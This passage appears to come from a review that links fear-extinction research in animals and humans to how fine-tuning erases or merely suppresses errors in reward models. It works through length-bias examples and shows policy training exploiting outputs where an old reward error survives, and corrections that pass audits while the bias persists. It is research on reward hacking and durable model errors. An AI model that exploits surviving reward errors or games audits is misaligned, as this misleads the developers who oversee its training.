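The last row does not fit a signal that rises only when things go better than expected. Patel and colleagues point to evidence that dopamine also responds to novelty and to events that stand out, whether good or bad. Their group had earlier found that boosting dopamine in the accumbens core when an expected shock did not come made extinction worse, whereas the Tonegawa laboratory found that dopamine in the posterior amygdala enables extinction. Dopamine's effect therefore seems to depend on which region receives it, and perhaps on what the animal has just learned to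 expect.

Other results limit what the animal findings imply about relapse in general. In *Altered Dopamine Signaling in Extinction-Deficient Mice*, Gunduz-Cinar, Fritz and colleagues (2025) found a normal number of dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area of a mouse strain that extinguishes fear poorly, so a shortage of these cells does not explain the deficit. In people, drugs that act on dopamine have only mild effects on processes related to fear extinction (*Dopaminergic drugs modulate fear extinction-related processes in humans, but effects are mild*). A drug that reaches the whole brain may raise dopamine both in regions where it helps extinction and in regions where it brings fear back.

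## Attempts to erase the original association or make extinction last

Exposure therapy applies extinction to anxiety disorders by having patients repeatedly face something they fear without coming to harm. The fear can return afterwards, as it does in rats. Researchers have tried to make the benefit last either by changing the association that conditioning stored or by strengthening whatever suppresses it. In the formula given earlier for Bouton's model, prediction = E − g × I, the first approach lowers E, the strength of the association. The second raises I, the strength of the inhibition, or g, the share of it that applies in a given situation.

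### Reconsolidation

A new memory becomes stable through consolidation, which takes time and requires brain cells to make new proteins. In 1968, Misanin, Miller and Lewis passed a strong electric current through animals' brains a day after fear conditioning. The animals stayed afraid unless they had briefly encountered the feared cue just before the current. In 2000, Nader, Schafe and LeDoux found a similar loss of fear when they presented the cue and then injected the lateral amygdala with a drug that blocks protein production.

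The usual explanation is reconsolidation, in which recalling a memory makes it unstable until the brain stores it again. During this period, a drug might disrupt the memory, and new information might change its content.

The effect of a reminder seems to depend on its length. According to Vaverková, Milton and Merlo (2020), in *Retrieval-Dependent Mechanisms Affecting Emotional Memory Persistence*, a brief presentation of the cue can destabilise the memory if the outcome differs from what the animal expects. A drug that blocks protein production then weakens the learned response. After a long presentation, the same drug impairs extinction, so the response stays strong. At intermediate lengths, which they call "limbo", the drug affects neither the original memory nor the extinction memory.

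Strong and old memories are harder to destabilise. In one experiment that Vaverková and colleagues describe, three minutes in a chamber was enough to destabilise an ordinary fear of it, but a stronger fear required ten. Such limits are plausible, but they mean that whenever a reminder fails to make a memory vulnerable, researchers can conclude that it was the wrong length. Vaverková and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the hypothesis unfalsifiable, and they call for a way to measure destabilisation in the brain independently of behaviour.

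### Extinction after a reminder

Monfils and colleagues (2009) tried to use the unstable period to change a fear memory without drugs. They taught rats to fear a tone, later played it once without shock, and then, after a pause, carried out ordinary extinction. According to Chalkia, Schroyens and colleagues (2020), in *No persistent attenuation of fear memories in humans*, fear did not return in rats that had extinction within six hours of the reminder, whether tested a month later, after unsignalled shocks or in a different context. It did return in rats that had extinction outside that period. *Neurochemical and molecular mechanisms underlying the retrieval-extinction effect* sets out the proposed explanation that the rats revised the original memory from "tone means shock" to "tone means no shock" instead of forming a second, competing memory.

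The result is puzzling because the reminder is itself an extinction trial. If both groups hear the tone equally often, the procedures differ only in the pause after the first tone. Gershman and colleagues explain the result without relying on reconsolidation. In their hidden-cause model, the animal takes an isolated reminder as evidence that the old cause is active again, so it uses the extinction trials that follow to update the old association.

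Schiller and colleagues (2010) reported the same effect in people. Participants saw blue and yellow squares, and one colour came with a mild shock to the wrist on 37.5% of its appearances. The next day, one group saw that colour once without shock ten minutes before extinction, a second group saw it six hours before, and a third had no reminder. A day later, the skin conductance response to that colour had returned in the other two groups but not in the ten-minute group. Some participants came back a year later and received shocks without the squares, and again only the ten-minute group showed no return of fear.

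### The replication record

Luyten and Beckers (2017) published their plan in advance and then repeated the rat experiment in *A preregistered, direct replication attempt of the retrieval-extinction effect in cued fear*. According to Chalkia and colleagues, Luyten and Beckers found no benefit from the reminder.

Chalkia and colleagues, who also work with Beckers, repeated the human experiment with the ten-minute group and the group without a reminder. They planned for 62 people per group, enough for a 90% chance of detecting a benefit as large as the average in earlier human studies of spontaneous recovery (a standardised difference of 0.53). Because the dangerous colour came with a shock on so few trials, many people did not learn the difference between the colours. Of 246 recruits, 82 failed the criteria for learning and 15 failed those for extinction. The study lost another 25 for other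 reasons, such as missed sessions, which left 124.

The table shows how much more strongly participants responded to the dangerous colour than to the safe one. The scores are fractions of each person's average response to the shock, after a square-root transformation.

| Stage | Reminder, then extinction | Extinction only |
|---|---|---|
| Last extinction trial, day 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| First trial, day 3 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
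| Last trial of further extinction, day 3 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| First trial after four shocks, day 3 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Fear returned in both groups, overnight and after the shocks. The overnight return was slightly larger in the reminder group, though the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35). Chalkia and colleagues tested for reinstatement on the third day instead of a year later, reasoning that if shocks don't bring the fear back after a year, they shouldn't after a day either.

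When Chalkia and colleagues applied the original study's published exclusion rules in their replication, they had to exclude far more people than Schiller and colleagues had reported. In a 2018 correction, Schiller and colleagues reported that they had tested 126 people, not 71, and had decided whom to exclude by judging the recordings while they collected and analysed the data. The rules in the correction do not fully match those decisions, since 3 included participants fail them and 9 excluded participants pass. In a separate reanalysis of the original data, Chalkia and two colleagues found that the apparent benefit depended heavily on the exclusions.

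Chalkia and colleagues doubt that the reminder works only in people who learn easily from occasional shocks, because they used the same shock schedule and similar exclusion rules and so should have selected the same kind of person.

Other studies in people have had mixed results. Chalkia and colleagues count about as many successes as failures among experiments that changed some part of the procedure. The successes include *Updating Fearful Memories with Extinction Training during Reconsolidation* (Oyarzún, Lopez-Barroso and colleagues, 2012), which used unpleasant sounds, and the failures include *Are fear memories erasable?* *Impact of a reminder/extinction procedure on threat-conditioned pupil size and skin conductance* compared two danger cues in the same people and gave a reminder of only one. Fear of both cues returned equally after new shocks, as measured by skin conductance in 68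 people and pupil size in 66. *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* concludes that only a minority of later studies have replicated the benefit.

A meta-analysis by Kredlow, Unger and Otto (2016) seems more favourable. It found a small-to-moderate benefit in people, which Carpenter, Pinaire and Hofmann (2019), in *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment*, give as a standardised difference of 0.40. In animals, it found no significant benefit for fear but a large one for memories of reward. The human estimate rests on little evidence. Only three of the eight human fear studies tested spontaneous recovery, and of those only Schiller's had reported that the reminder prevented it. Another of the three had reported no benefit but contributed one of 0.59 to the meta-analysis, which used a different measure of recovery that was sensitive to small differences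 between the groups at the end of extinction. Smaller studies also tended to show larger effects, a common sign that journals have published positive results selectively.

Other findings raise doubts about the reconsolidation account. Two groups found that extinction worked better when the reminder came after it, too late to open the memory to revision by extinction. *The role of prediction error and memory destabilization in extinction of cued-fear* measured how readily rats relearned their fear. The expected benefit of the reminder did not appear in its first experiment. In the second, which used more extinction trials, the effect on relearning did not depend on whether the reminder ended without a shock. The reconsolidation account predicts that it would, because a shock that arrives as expected gives the rat no reason to revise its memory.

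There is currently little good evidence that a reminder before extinction prevents the return of fear in people, and the direct replication in rats also failed. Some effect could still exist in a subgroup. A reanalysis of older data from 215 rodents found lasting reductions in fear in about a third of them, though the researchers defined these subgroups partly by the animals' responses after extinction. None of this refutes reconsolidation itself, for which drug experiments provide separate but mixed evidence. Vaverková and colleagues cite both successes and failures with propranolol, a drug that blocks some effects of adrenaline, and *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation* (2022) reports a laboratory's failure to replicate its own earlier finding.

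### Gradual extinction

In *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* (2013), Gershman and colleagues made the shocks gradually rarer instead of stopping them all at once. They reasoned that small prediction errors should lead the animal to revise the old association rather than infer a new cause. In tests of spontaneous recovery and reinstatement, rats' fear returned less after gradual extinction than after standard extinction.

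*Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain* (Kennedy, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes six further experiments on gradual extinction in male and female rats. According to a referee's summary published with the paper, less fear returned after gradual extinction than after standard extinction in all six. But the method worked only when extinction began one day after conditioning, not 21 days after.

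The hidden-cause model can explain this limit. In the earlier worked example, extinction began one time unit after training, and the old cause had a weight of 2.93 against 0.1 for a new cause. If extinction begins 100 units after training, the old cause's weight is about 0.096. The animal is then about as likely to infer a new cause as the old one before it knows whether a shock will come, so keeping the errors small does much less to protect the link with the old cause. If this explanation is right, gradual extinction may help little with the long-standing fears that bring people to therapy.

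*Enhancing fear extinction* (Trask and Ferrara, 2024), a commentary on the six experiments, concludes only that gradual reduction "may weaken negative memories in the long term". This caution is reasonable, because stronger or more general inhibition would also reduce the return of fear.

### A new environment before the reminder

A reminder before extinction can also fail when the memory is old. In *A novelty-retrieval-extinction paradigm leads to persistent attenuation of remote fear memories*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2020) tested mice that had learned to fear a tone 30 days earlier. Neither a reminder before extinction nor five minutes in an unfamiliar open arena prevented the fear from returning. The fear was persistently reduced when they put the mice in the arena, gave the reminder two hours later and then extinguished the fear. They reasoned that a new experience triggers the production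 of proteins that can help stabilise other learning at around the same time.

Huang and colleagues tested in three ways whether freezing returned. A month after extinction, freezing had increased in mice that had received only extinction, only the reminder or only the arena, but not in those that had received the combination. When mice underwent extinction in a second chamber and then returned to the first, freezing increased after ordinary extinction but not after the combination. Five unsignalled shocks produced the same pattern. Visits to the arena improved the memory of extinction only when they took place two or three hours before the reminder, and visits to a familiar arena had no effect.

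The groups were small, with 8 to 12 mice in each test of return. Huang and colleagues based their conclusions on comparisons within each group, where freezing rose significantly in the control mice but not in the treated mice. A non-significant rise in so few animals doesn't show that none of the fear returned. The researchers also did not test relearning, so it is possible that the treated mice would have regained their fear quickly if the tone had predicted shock again.

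The treated mice also had more acetylation, a chemical change to the proteins around which DNA is wound, in the hippocampus. Earlier work linked this change to the updating of old memories. The increase is a sign that the brain was more ready to learn, but it doesn't show whether the mice updated the old memory or formed a new safety memory, because both require learning.

### Extinction in young animals

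The most striking evidence of erasure comes from very young rodents. *Age-specific sex effects in extinction of conditioned fear in rodents* reviews experiments in which 18-day-old male and female rats learned to fear a cue equally well and extinguished at the same rate. The males then showed no renewal, reinstatement or spontaneous recovery. Earlier studies of young males had found the same, and some of the researchers concluded that extinction erases fear at this age. But the females showed all three kinds of relapse, so young rats are not generally resistant to it.

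Gogolla, Caroni, Lüthi and Herry (2009), in *Perineuronal nets protect fear memories from erasure*, proposed a physical reason why extinguished fear can return in adult animals but not in young ones. Perineuronal nets are meshes of proteins and sugars that form around some neurons as the brain matures. In the mouse amygdala, they appear at about the age when extinguished fear starts to return. When Gogolla and colleagues broke down the nets in adult mice with an enzyme, fear that the mice learned afterwards no longer returned after extinction. Fear learned before the treatment could still return, which suggests that the nets matter when the memory forms.

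This is better evidence than the comparison between young and old animals, because the researchers changed one feature of the adult brain and the return of fear changed with it. The conclusion still assumes that fear failed to return because the original association was erased. The enzyme could have made extinction more effective in some other way, for example by strengthening the new inhibitory learning.

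Young animals might also show no return of fear because they learn little about context. If an immature rat learns to inhibit its fear but does not connect the inhibition with the chamber, g in the formula would be close to 1 everywhere, and moving the rat would not bring the fear back even if E were intact. Young male rodents rely less on the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex in extinction than older ones. But when the hippocampus was temporarily inactivated during extinction in 18-day-old rats, females still showed renewal and males still did not, so the hippocampus alone probably does not explain the difference.

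Three-month-old mice showed reinstatement, but 11-month-old mice did not. Access to a running wheel from the age of eight months restored reinstatement in the older males but not the older females. Whether fear returns after a reminder therefore depends partly on the animal's condition, and a lack of reinstatement may be weak evidence of what extinction did to the memory.

### Strengthening suppression

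Methods can strengthen suppression without changing the original association. In the earlier example, a 40% match with the extinction chamber left a prediction of 0.6. If extinction in varied places raises the match to 80%, the prediction falls to 0.2.

| Method | Kind of return | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction in several contexts | Renewal | Less renewal in the laboratory and after exposure therapy for specific phobias |
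| A neutral cue during extinction and again at the test | Spontaneous recovery and renewal | Less of both in rats, with promising results in patients |
| Three-minute visits to the extinguished chamber, once a week | Spontaneous recovery | No recovery in rats at 28 days |
| Many more extinction trials | Renewal | Renewal still occurred |
| 12 extinction sessions instead of 2 | Rapid reacquisition | No reliable difference in rats |
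| Occasional pairings during extinction | Rapid reacquisition | Slower relearning in animals |

Carpenter and colleagues review the evidence on varied contexts and on neutral cues, which they call retrieval cues. A therapist could have a patient practise public speaking in several rooms, or carry an object from the sessions into daily life. A retrieval cue helps only where it is present.

Haubrich and colleagues tested the weekly visits in rats. Without the visits, fear of a chamber returned by 21 days after extinction. Three-minute visits 7, 14 and 21 days after the first test added only nine minutes to a 30-minute extinction session, yet they prevented the fear from returning on day 28. Haubrich and colleagues attribute this to repeated recall, which strengthened the extinction memory before it had faded. The visits were also further extinction, so they could have weakened the original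 association.

More extinction trials in one place do little to prevent renewal, since the rat still learns only about that place. Spacing the trials may help more. In Bouton's rats, the conditioned response recovered less when the gaps between extinction trials matched the delay before the test, and An and colleagues found signs that repeated sessions had erased the original association.

Extinguishing several cues together should weaken each one more than extinguishing them separately, because their strengths add up to a larger error. Suppose a tone and a light each keep a strength of 0.2 after extinction, too little to cause freezing. Presenting either one alone without shock produces an error of 0.2, and at a learning rate of 0.3 its strength falls by 0.06. Presenting them together produces an error of 0.4, so each falls by 0.12. The error-correction rule predicts that every kind of return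 will be weaker, because less of the association remains.

In *Rethinking Extinction*, Dunsmoor, Niv and colleagues (2015) describe "protection from extinction", in which an animal does not learn that a cue is safe because another stimulus or action seems to explain the missing shock. For example, if a tone has strength 1 and a safety signal has strength −1, the combined prediction is 0, so the absence of shock causes no error and the tone keeps all its strength. This can also happen in therapy when patients rely on safety behaviours, such as always taking a friend to a crowded place.

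Experimenters can also replace the expected outcome with a harmless or pleasant one instead of omitting it. This gives the cue a definite new meaning, which might compete better with the old one. The old meaning can remain, though, as it did in Delamater's rats when he paired a cue with a different food, so the original response could return after a delay or a change of place.

The drug D-cycloserine helps extinction learning by acting on receptors in the amygdala. Carpenter and colleagues report a small average improvement when patients take it with exposure therapy. Patients who finish a session with little fear seem to improve more on the drug than on a placebo, while those who finish still afraid seem to improve less. The drug may strengthen whatever the patient has just learned, including that the situation is still frightening.

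### What a claim of erasure has to show

A procedure should prevent at least the four kinds of return before anyone claims that it erased an association. The response should stay low after a long delay, in other contexts and after the outcome occurs on its own, and relearning should be no faster than first learning. Few experiments in this field have used all four tests. Huang's mice and the young male rats passed the first three, but these studies did not report the fourth.

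The experiments on each kind of return showed that a test can miss a surviving association if it comes too soon or if the reminder shocks come in a different room from the test. Testing a treatment also requires directly comparing how much the response returned in each group. Researchers may have to exclude participants who fail to learn or extinguish, but they should set the exclusion rules before anyone sees the results.

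An animal could pass all four tests without any erasure. Suppose E stays at 1 and a stronger procedure raises I to 2.5. In a chamber with a 40% match, the prediction is 1 − 0.4 × 2.5 = 0, so fear does not return there. In the extinction chamber, the prediction is 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, so the rat needs several pairings to overcome the inhibition and show any fear. It might relearn more slowly than a naive rat even though it has lost none of the original association. Dunsmoor and colleagues also point out that weak recovery may reflect stronger inhibition, and they note that no positive sign of erasure was known.

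A single cue can be associated with several features of an outcome, including its emotional force, sensory details and timing. Extinction might erase one of these associations, inhibit another and leave a third unchanged.

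## What further training does to a reward model's old error

Fine-tuning a reward model on corrected labels can erase an old error or suppress it, and the reasons are easiest to see in a model small enough to work out by hand. The following example is an illustration and describes no real system. It scores an answer as

reward = w1 × length + w2 × length-in-D

Length is measured in hundreds of tokens. Length-in-D equals length for prompts in domain D, here medical questions, and 0 for all other prompts. The formula leaves out quality, so any preference for length is an error. The model starts with w1 = 1 and w2 = 0, so every extra hundred tokens earns one point in every domain. If two equally good answers differ by a hundred tokens, the model predicts that people will choose the longer one 73% of the time.

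Suppose the developers notice the error on medical questions and collect new labels for pairs of equally good medical answers. In these labels, people choose the longer answer half the time. The model fits them if length adds nothing to the score in D, which requires w1 + w2 = 0. As with the tone and the chamber, this is one equation for two unknowns. The weights (0, 0), (0.5, −0.5) and (1, −1) all fit, and more medical pairs of this kind would not distinguish them. This is a case of the ambiguity described earlier, which *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises formally for several kinds of data. The solution the model reaches depends on its starting weights and the other training data.

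### Four corrections compared

The simplest correction is to continue training on only the new medical pairs. We assume that both weights have the same learning rate and that training doesn't use weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The two features have the same value on a medical question, so each step changes both weights equally. Their sum has to fall by 1, so each falls by 0.5, and training ends at (0.5, −0.5).

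This is a case of a general result. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, analyse linear models that have more weights than the data can pin down. Training to convergence on new data then reaches the solution closest to the starting weights. In their notation,

new weights = old weights + X⁺(y − X × old weights)

where X holds the features, y holds the targets and X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X, which divides the error among the weights. Here X is (1, 1), y is 0 and the old weights are (1, 0), so the error is −1 and each weight takes half of it. Evron and colleagues assume a squared error, whereas reward models use the logistic loss. The same logic holds in this example because, as Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) point out in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, the slope of the logistic loss is also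 a multiple of the input. Medical pairs can therefore only raise or lower both weights together.

Outside D, half of the error remains. The model now predicts that when two answers differ by 100 tokens, people will choose the longer one 62% of the time. In the earlier example of policy training, the old error multiplied the probability of a 230-token answer relative to a 100-token one by about 13. Half the error multiplies it by 3.7.

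Developers might instead combine the relabelled medical pairs with the old labels from other domains, to keep the model's behaviour steady elsewhere. The old labels fit only if w1 = 1, so w2 must be −1 to fit the medical pairs. This is pure suppression, like the earlier correction that left b unchanged and added an offsetting term.

This situation could easily arise in practice. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a production system for chat models, reports that new reward models keep their accuracy on older batches of preference data as new batches come in. That is desirable if the older labels are sound, but if people favoured long answers in those batches, keeping accuracy on them means keeping the error. Adding corrected medical pairs without removing the flawed ones is worse still. If the two kinds are equally common, people choose the answer with 100 extra tokens in about 62%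 of the medical pairs, and a bonus of 0.47 points remains even in D.

If the developers relabel every domain and train on all the data together, w1 and w1 + w2 must both be 0, so training ends at (0, 0) and the error is gone. Retraining from scratch on the medical pairs alone also ends at (0, 0), because the weights start there and already fit the new labels.

| Correction | w1 | w2 | Points per extra 100 tokens in D | Points per extra 100 tokens elsewhere |
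|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on relabelled D pairs | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Relabelled D pairs with old labels elsewhere | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Relabel every domain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrain from scratch on relabelled D pairs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four models score medical answers identically. The last two have equal weights for different reasons. The third learned from labels in every domain that length has no value. The fourth has no preference for length outside D only because none of its training data taught it one.

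Correcting domains one at a time can also bring back error in a domain that was already corrected. Suppose the developers fine-tune on medical pairs, which gives (0.5, −0.5), and then only on relabelled pairs from the other domains. The second round lowers w1 to 0 and leaves w2 at −0.5, so the model now penalises long medical answers. Evron and colleagues call this kind of loss forgetting, and find that after one pass through two tasks it is greatest when the tasks' data directions are at an intermediate angle. Here the directions, (1, 1) and (1, 0), are 45 degrees apart. Repeating the two rounds halves the medical error each time.

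The correction splits evenly only if both weights learn at the same rate. If w2 learned three times as fast as w1, fine-tuning on medical pairs would end with w1 at 0.75 and w2 at −0.75. Adding features specific to medicine also leaves more of the error in w1. With nine such features, the correction would be divided among ten weights, and w1 would fall only to 0.9. Correcting more domains lowers w1 further. If each of nine domains has its own feature and the developers relabel pairs from all nine, the error left in a tenth domain is 0.1. Similarly, extinction in several contexts reduces renewal.

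### Why the prompt alone cannot suppress the error

In the Rescorla-Wagner account, the chamber alone can reduce a rat's fear, because its negative strength adds to the tone's positive strength. A feature of the prompt cannot do this in a reward model. Suppose the second feature is 1 for a medical question and 0 otherwise, with weight w3. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so w3 cancels when the model compares two answers to the same question, and the whole correction must come from w1. Fine-tuning on medical pairs would then lower w1 to 0 and remove the error in every domain. In the rat's case the chamber's strength does not cancel, because the rat predicts from the tone and chamber together whether a shock will follow. Adding a negative w3 by hand would not help either, because the usual form of policy training also ignores anything that depends only on the prompt, as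 Lamparth and colleagues note.

Suppression by the prompt therefore requires an interaction feature, one that combines the prompt with a property of the answer, such as length-in-D. This corresponds to "tone in chamber B", or to Bouton's context-dependent inhibition. Large networks can form such features easily because they process the prompt and the answer together before producing a score.

Fine-tuning can also suppress a reward model's preference for long answers by penalising another property of those answers. If the longer medical answers in the correction pairs always contain proportionally more bullet points, fine-tuning can apply half of the correction to bullet points instead of length. The model then still rewards long answers in plain prose, and it penalises bullet points in every domain.

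### Counterparts of the four effects

Renewal has the closest counterpart in reward models. When a corrected model scores answers in a domain that the correction data did not cover, the old length bonus returns, at half strength after fine-tuning on D alone and at full strength after pure suppression. The model does not have to relearn the bonus, because the weight that rewards length never reached 0.

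Policy training can also move the policy out of the corrected region. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, explain that training makes a policy's outputs diverge from the ones that trained the reward model, so the reward model scores unfamiliar answers. Suppose fine-tuning produced (0.5, −0.5), but the second feature works only for medical answers under 300 tokens because the correction pairs contained no longer ones. An answer of 500 tokens then scores 2.5 points, and an equally good answer under 300 tokens scores 0. At β = 0.5, the ideal policy multiplies the long answer's probability relative to the short one's by about 150. Policy training therefore favours the outputs for which the old error survives, without anyone changing the context as an experimenter does when moving a rat to another chamber to produce renewal.

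The same gap affects corrections that edit the reward model directly. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) leave the hidden layers unchanged and adjust only the output weights. They subtract part or all of the weights' component along a direction that varies with an unwanted attribute such as length. If the developers estimated this direction from medical answers alone, a full-strength edit in the two-weight example would give (0.5, −0.5), as fine-tuning did. If half of the answers were medical and lengths varied equally in both halves, the direction would be (1, 0.5) and the edit would give (0.2, −0.4). Each extra hundred tokens would then add 0.2 points to answers outside medicine and subtract 0.2 from medical answers, so on average the score would not depend on length. Lamparth and colleagues observe that a full correction of this kind necessarily passes an audit of the targeted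 feature if the audit uses the same distribution the developers used to estimate the correction.

Spontaneous recovery has no direct counterpart in a frozen network. The questions people ask may change over time, but that would be renewal, much as Bouton treats elapsed time as a change of context. A closer counterpart requires further training with weight decay. Suppose a model at (1, −1) continues to train on flawed labels from other domains but receives no medical pairs. The flawed labels keep w1 near 1, but no data maintain w2. If w2 shrinks by 1% with each pass through the data, it halves after 69 passes, and the model again gives about half a point for every extra hundred tokens of a medical answer. This resembles the proposal by Paskewitz and colleagues that inhibition fades while the original association does not.

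Reinstatement is harder to translate, because it involves presenting the outcome without the cue, and a preference label always belongs to a particular pair of answers. Bouton's explanation, that the animal comes to expect danger in the room, also does not carry over, because an expectation tied only to the prompt cancels when two answers to that prompt are compared. The nearest equivalent is later training on flawed labels from another domain, which brings the error back in the corrected domain. For example, if new flawed labels for legal questions push w1 back up to 1, a model that started at (0.5, −0.5) moves to (1, −0.5) and again rewards long medical answers, although it has seen no new flawed medical labels.

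The return of an old error after later training is evidence of its survival only if a reward model that was never trained on flawed labels picks up less of the error from the same data. The legal labels above would move an erased model from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and it would show the full error on medical questions. A purely suppressed model would stay at (1, −1) and show no error there. In this example, the error returns most strongly in the model that had lost it completely, because what that model learns about legal answers spreads to medicine and no other weight opposes it.

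To test for rapid reacquisition, the developers would train the corrected model on flawed medical labels again and check whether it learns the error faster than a new model does. In the two-weight model, only the sum of the weights matters on medical questions. That sum is 0 in all four corrected models, so each relearns the error at the same rate as a new model that starts from (0, 0). If a real reward model relearned the error faster, the cause would have to be something the example leaves out.

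### Features that outlast a corrected output layer

A real network learns its own features in its hidden layers, and its output layer then weights them. A slightly larger example includes both steps: reward = a × v × length, where v is how strongly the hidden layers represent length and a is the output weight. Both start at 1. If the developers retrain only the output layer on corrected labels, a falls to 0 and v stays at 1. The error disappears from the scores, but the network still represents length.

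When flawed labels return, the product a × v initially grows at a rate proportional to a² + v². This sum is 1 for the corrected network and 0.02 for a new network that starts with a and v both at 0.1, so the corrected network relearns the error 50 times faster at first. This rapid reacquisition comes from the surviving feature. If the developers retrain both layers, a and v shrink towards 0 together and the advantage disappears.

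Research on image classifiers suggests that the first case is common. These studies look at spurious features, such as the background behind an animal, which predict the label in the training data but aren't relevant to it. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that networks learn both the relevant and the spurious features, and that retraining only the last layer on a small dataset without the correlation can match the best methods on standard benchmarks. Methods that train the whole network to do well on every group may also work mainly by reweighting features in the last layer. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that such reweighting largely explains the gains of group DRO, a leading method that minimizes the loss on the group where it is highest.

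In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained networks on artificial datasets where they could control the strength of the spurious feature. The networks formed separate sets of neurons for the relevant and spurious features. When the two features agreed in 90% of the examples, the network kept the spurious one even after long training and with regularisation, which penalises large weights. When they agreed in about 60%, the spurious feature faded as the network learned the relevant one. Retraining the last layer worked mainly by reducing the output weights of the spurious neurons.

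Their analysis also shows why the feature persists. Let λ be the share of examples in which the features agree, and let c and s be the contributions of the relevant and spurious features to the score. The average loss is

−λ log sigmoid(c + s) − (1 − λ) log sigmoid(c − s)

Learning to recognise quality does not remove a reward model's old error unless the data change too. With λ at 0.9, the loss is lowest at s = 2.2 if the network has not yet learned the relevant feature (c = 0), and the best value of s falls only to 1.1 as c grows large. With λ at 0.6, it falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and with balanced data it is 0 throughout. If the better answer is also the longer one in 90% of preference pairs, a reward model that already judges quality well may therefore still lower its loss by rewarding length.

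Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, ran a test that resembles retraining an animal after extinction. The network had to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and blond men were rare in the training data. After training with group DRO, it reached 86.3% accuracy on the group it handled worst. They then froze the hidden layers and trained a new output layer on the original biased data. Accuracy on the worst group fell to 40.7%, close to the 40.0% of a network trained without any correction. Using the frozen features, a separate classifier correctly predicted the person's sex 92.5% of the time.

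The hidden layers of the corrected network thus gave almost no protection against relearning the bias. Deng and colleagues caution that this result does not show the corrected network still used the person's sex in its own decisions. They also did not measure whether it relearned the bias faster than a new network would have learned it. When they added a training penalty that pulled together the average features of men and women with the same hair colour, the new output layer reached 64.1% and the separate classifier's accuracy fell to 72.2%. Changing the hidden features therefore made the correction more durable, but only partly.

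Retraining every layer can remove an old error more fully than retraining only the last one. Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in a large image dataset, trained a network on the dataset and then adapted the network to other tasks. When the new training data showed the square equally often in every class, retraining only the last layer did not fully remove the network's sensitivity to it, but retraining all the layers did. In another experiment, dogs in the first dataset always appeared with people. The network still associated people with dogs after all its layers had been retrained on a second dataset that contained no people. This matches fine-tuning on D alone, because training on data that never include a feature does little to change its weight.

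*Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2023) gives the strongest evidence that fine-tuning can overwrite an old bias. Wang and Russakovsky trained a network to tell men from women, then fine-tuned all its layers to detect other attributes. They measured bias as the gap between women and men in the rate of false detections, and compared the network with one that had first learned a less gendered task. With enough new images, the two networks' gaps became equal, at around 512 images for earrings and 4,096 for bags under the eyes. Wang and Russakovsky think Salman and colleagues were more pessimistic because the latter froze layers. However, the new images included both men and women, so the correction covered the cases where Wang and Russakovsky measured bias, and the (1, −1) model would pass an equivalent test on medical questions.

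### Regularisation and pretraining

Regularisation can favour either erasure or suppression. After fine-tuning on medical pairs alone, weight decay would eventually bring the weights from (0.5, −0.5) to (0, 0), because every pair of opposite weights fits the medical labels equally well and decay favours the smallest. This takes many passes, and reward model training is often short. Wolf and colleagues used five passes through the data, which would remove about 5% of the remaining error at a decay of 1% per pass.

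Penalties that protect earlier learning have the opposite effect. *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data* (2023) proves that one such penalty prevents all forgetting in linear regression if one set of weights can fit every task. It penalizes changes to the weights according to how much they would alter predictions on the earlier data. In the two-weight example, a weak penalty of this kind based on non-medical pairs would discourage changes to w1 and leave w2 free, so fine-tuning on medical pairs would end at (1, −1). *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) notes that the standard assumption of compatible tasks excludes cases where forgetting helps because a new task contradicts an old one. Relabelling is such a case, since developers want the model to forget the old labels.

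Starting again from fresh weights avoids these problems, and it can also improve performance on new examples when there are no old errors to remove. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019) found that networks trained first on half of a dataset and then on all of it did significantly worse on new examples than networks trained on all of it from the start, though none of the labels had changed. Logistic regression, a simpler linear method, showed no significant loss. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) found that penalising large weights closed the gap in most small networks but not in a larger one, where resetting the last layer worked well. Early training can therefore leave effects in a deep network that the two-weight example cannot represent.

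Retraining a reward model from scratch removes what the flawed labels taught it, but it does not remove an error that the base model already had. Such retraining usually starts from a pretrained language model, whose weights are far from zero. Wolf and colleagues, for example, started each new reward model from the same language model with a random output layer. If pretraining had already left w1 at 0.4, retraining on medical pairs alone would end at (0.2, −0.2), and some preference for length would remain elsewhere. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports lasting differences between reward models trained on identical preference data from different base models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports that cognitive biases in language models depend more on the pretrained model than on the instruction data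 used afterwards.

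## Behaviour that returns in fine-tuned language models

Most experiments on what survives fine-tuning use language models that write text, not reward models that score it. The results are still relevant to reward models, which are usually language models with a scoring output. Both kinds of model get their hidden layers from the same pretraining, and fine-tuning changes those layers through the same kind of gradient steps. If those steps often leave old behaviour stored in a language model, they can probably do the same in a reward model.

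However, this is only indirect evidence about reward models. A feature of the prompt alone can hide an error in a language model, which converts the prompt directly into probabilities for the next word, but not in a reward model. Fine-tuning may therefore tie behaviour to a context more easily in a language model. The experiments also concern harmful answers and memorised facts, not preferences for features such as length. They apply more directly to the policy, which is a language model.

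### Misaligned answers that depend on the prompt

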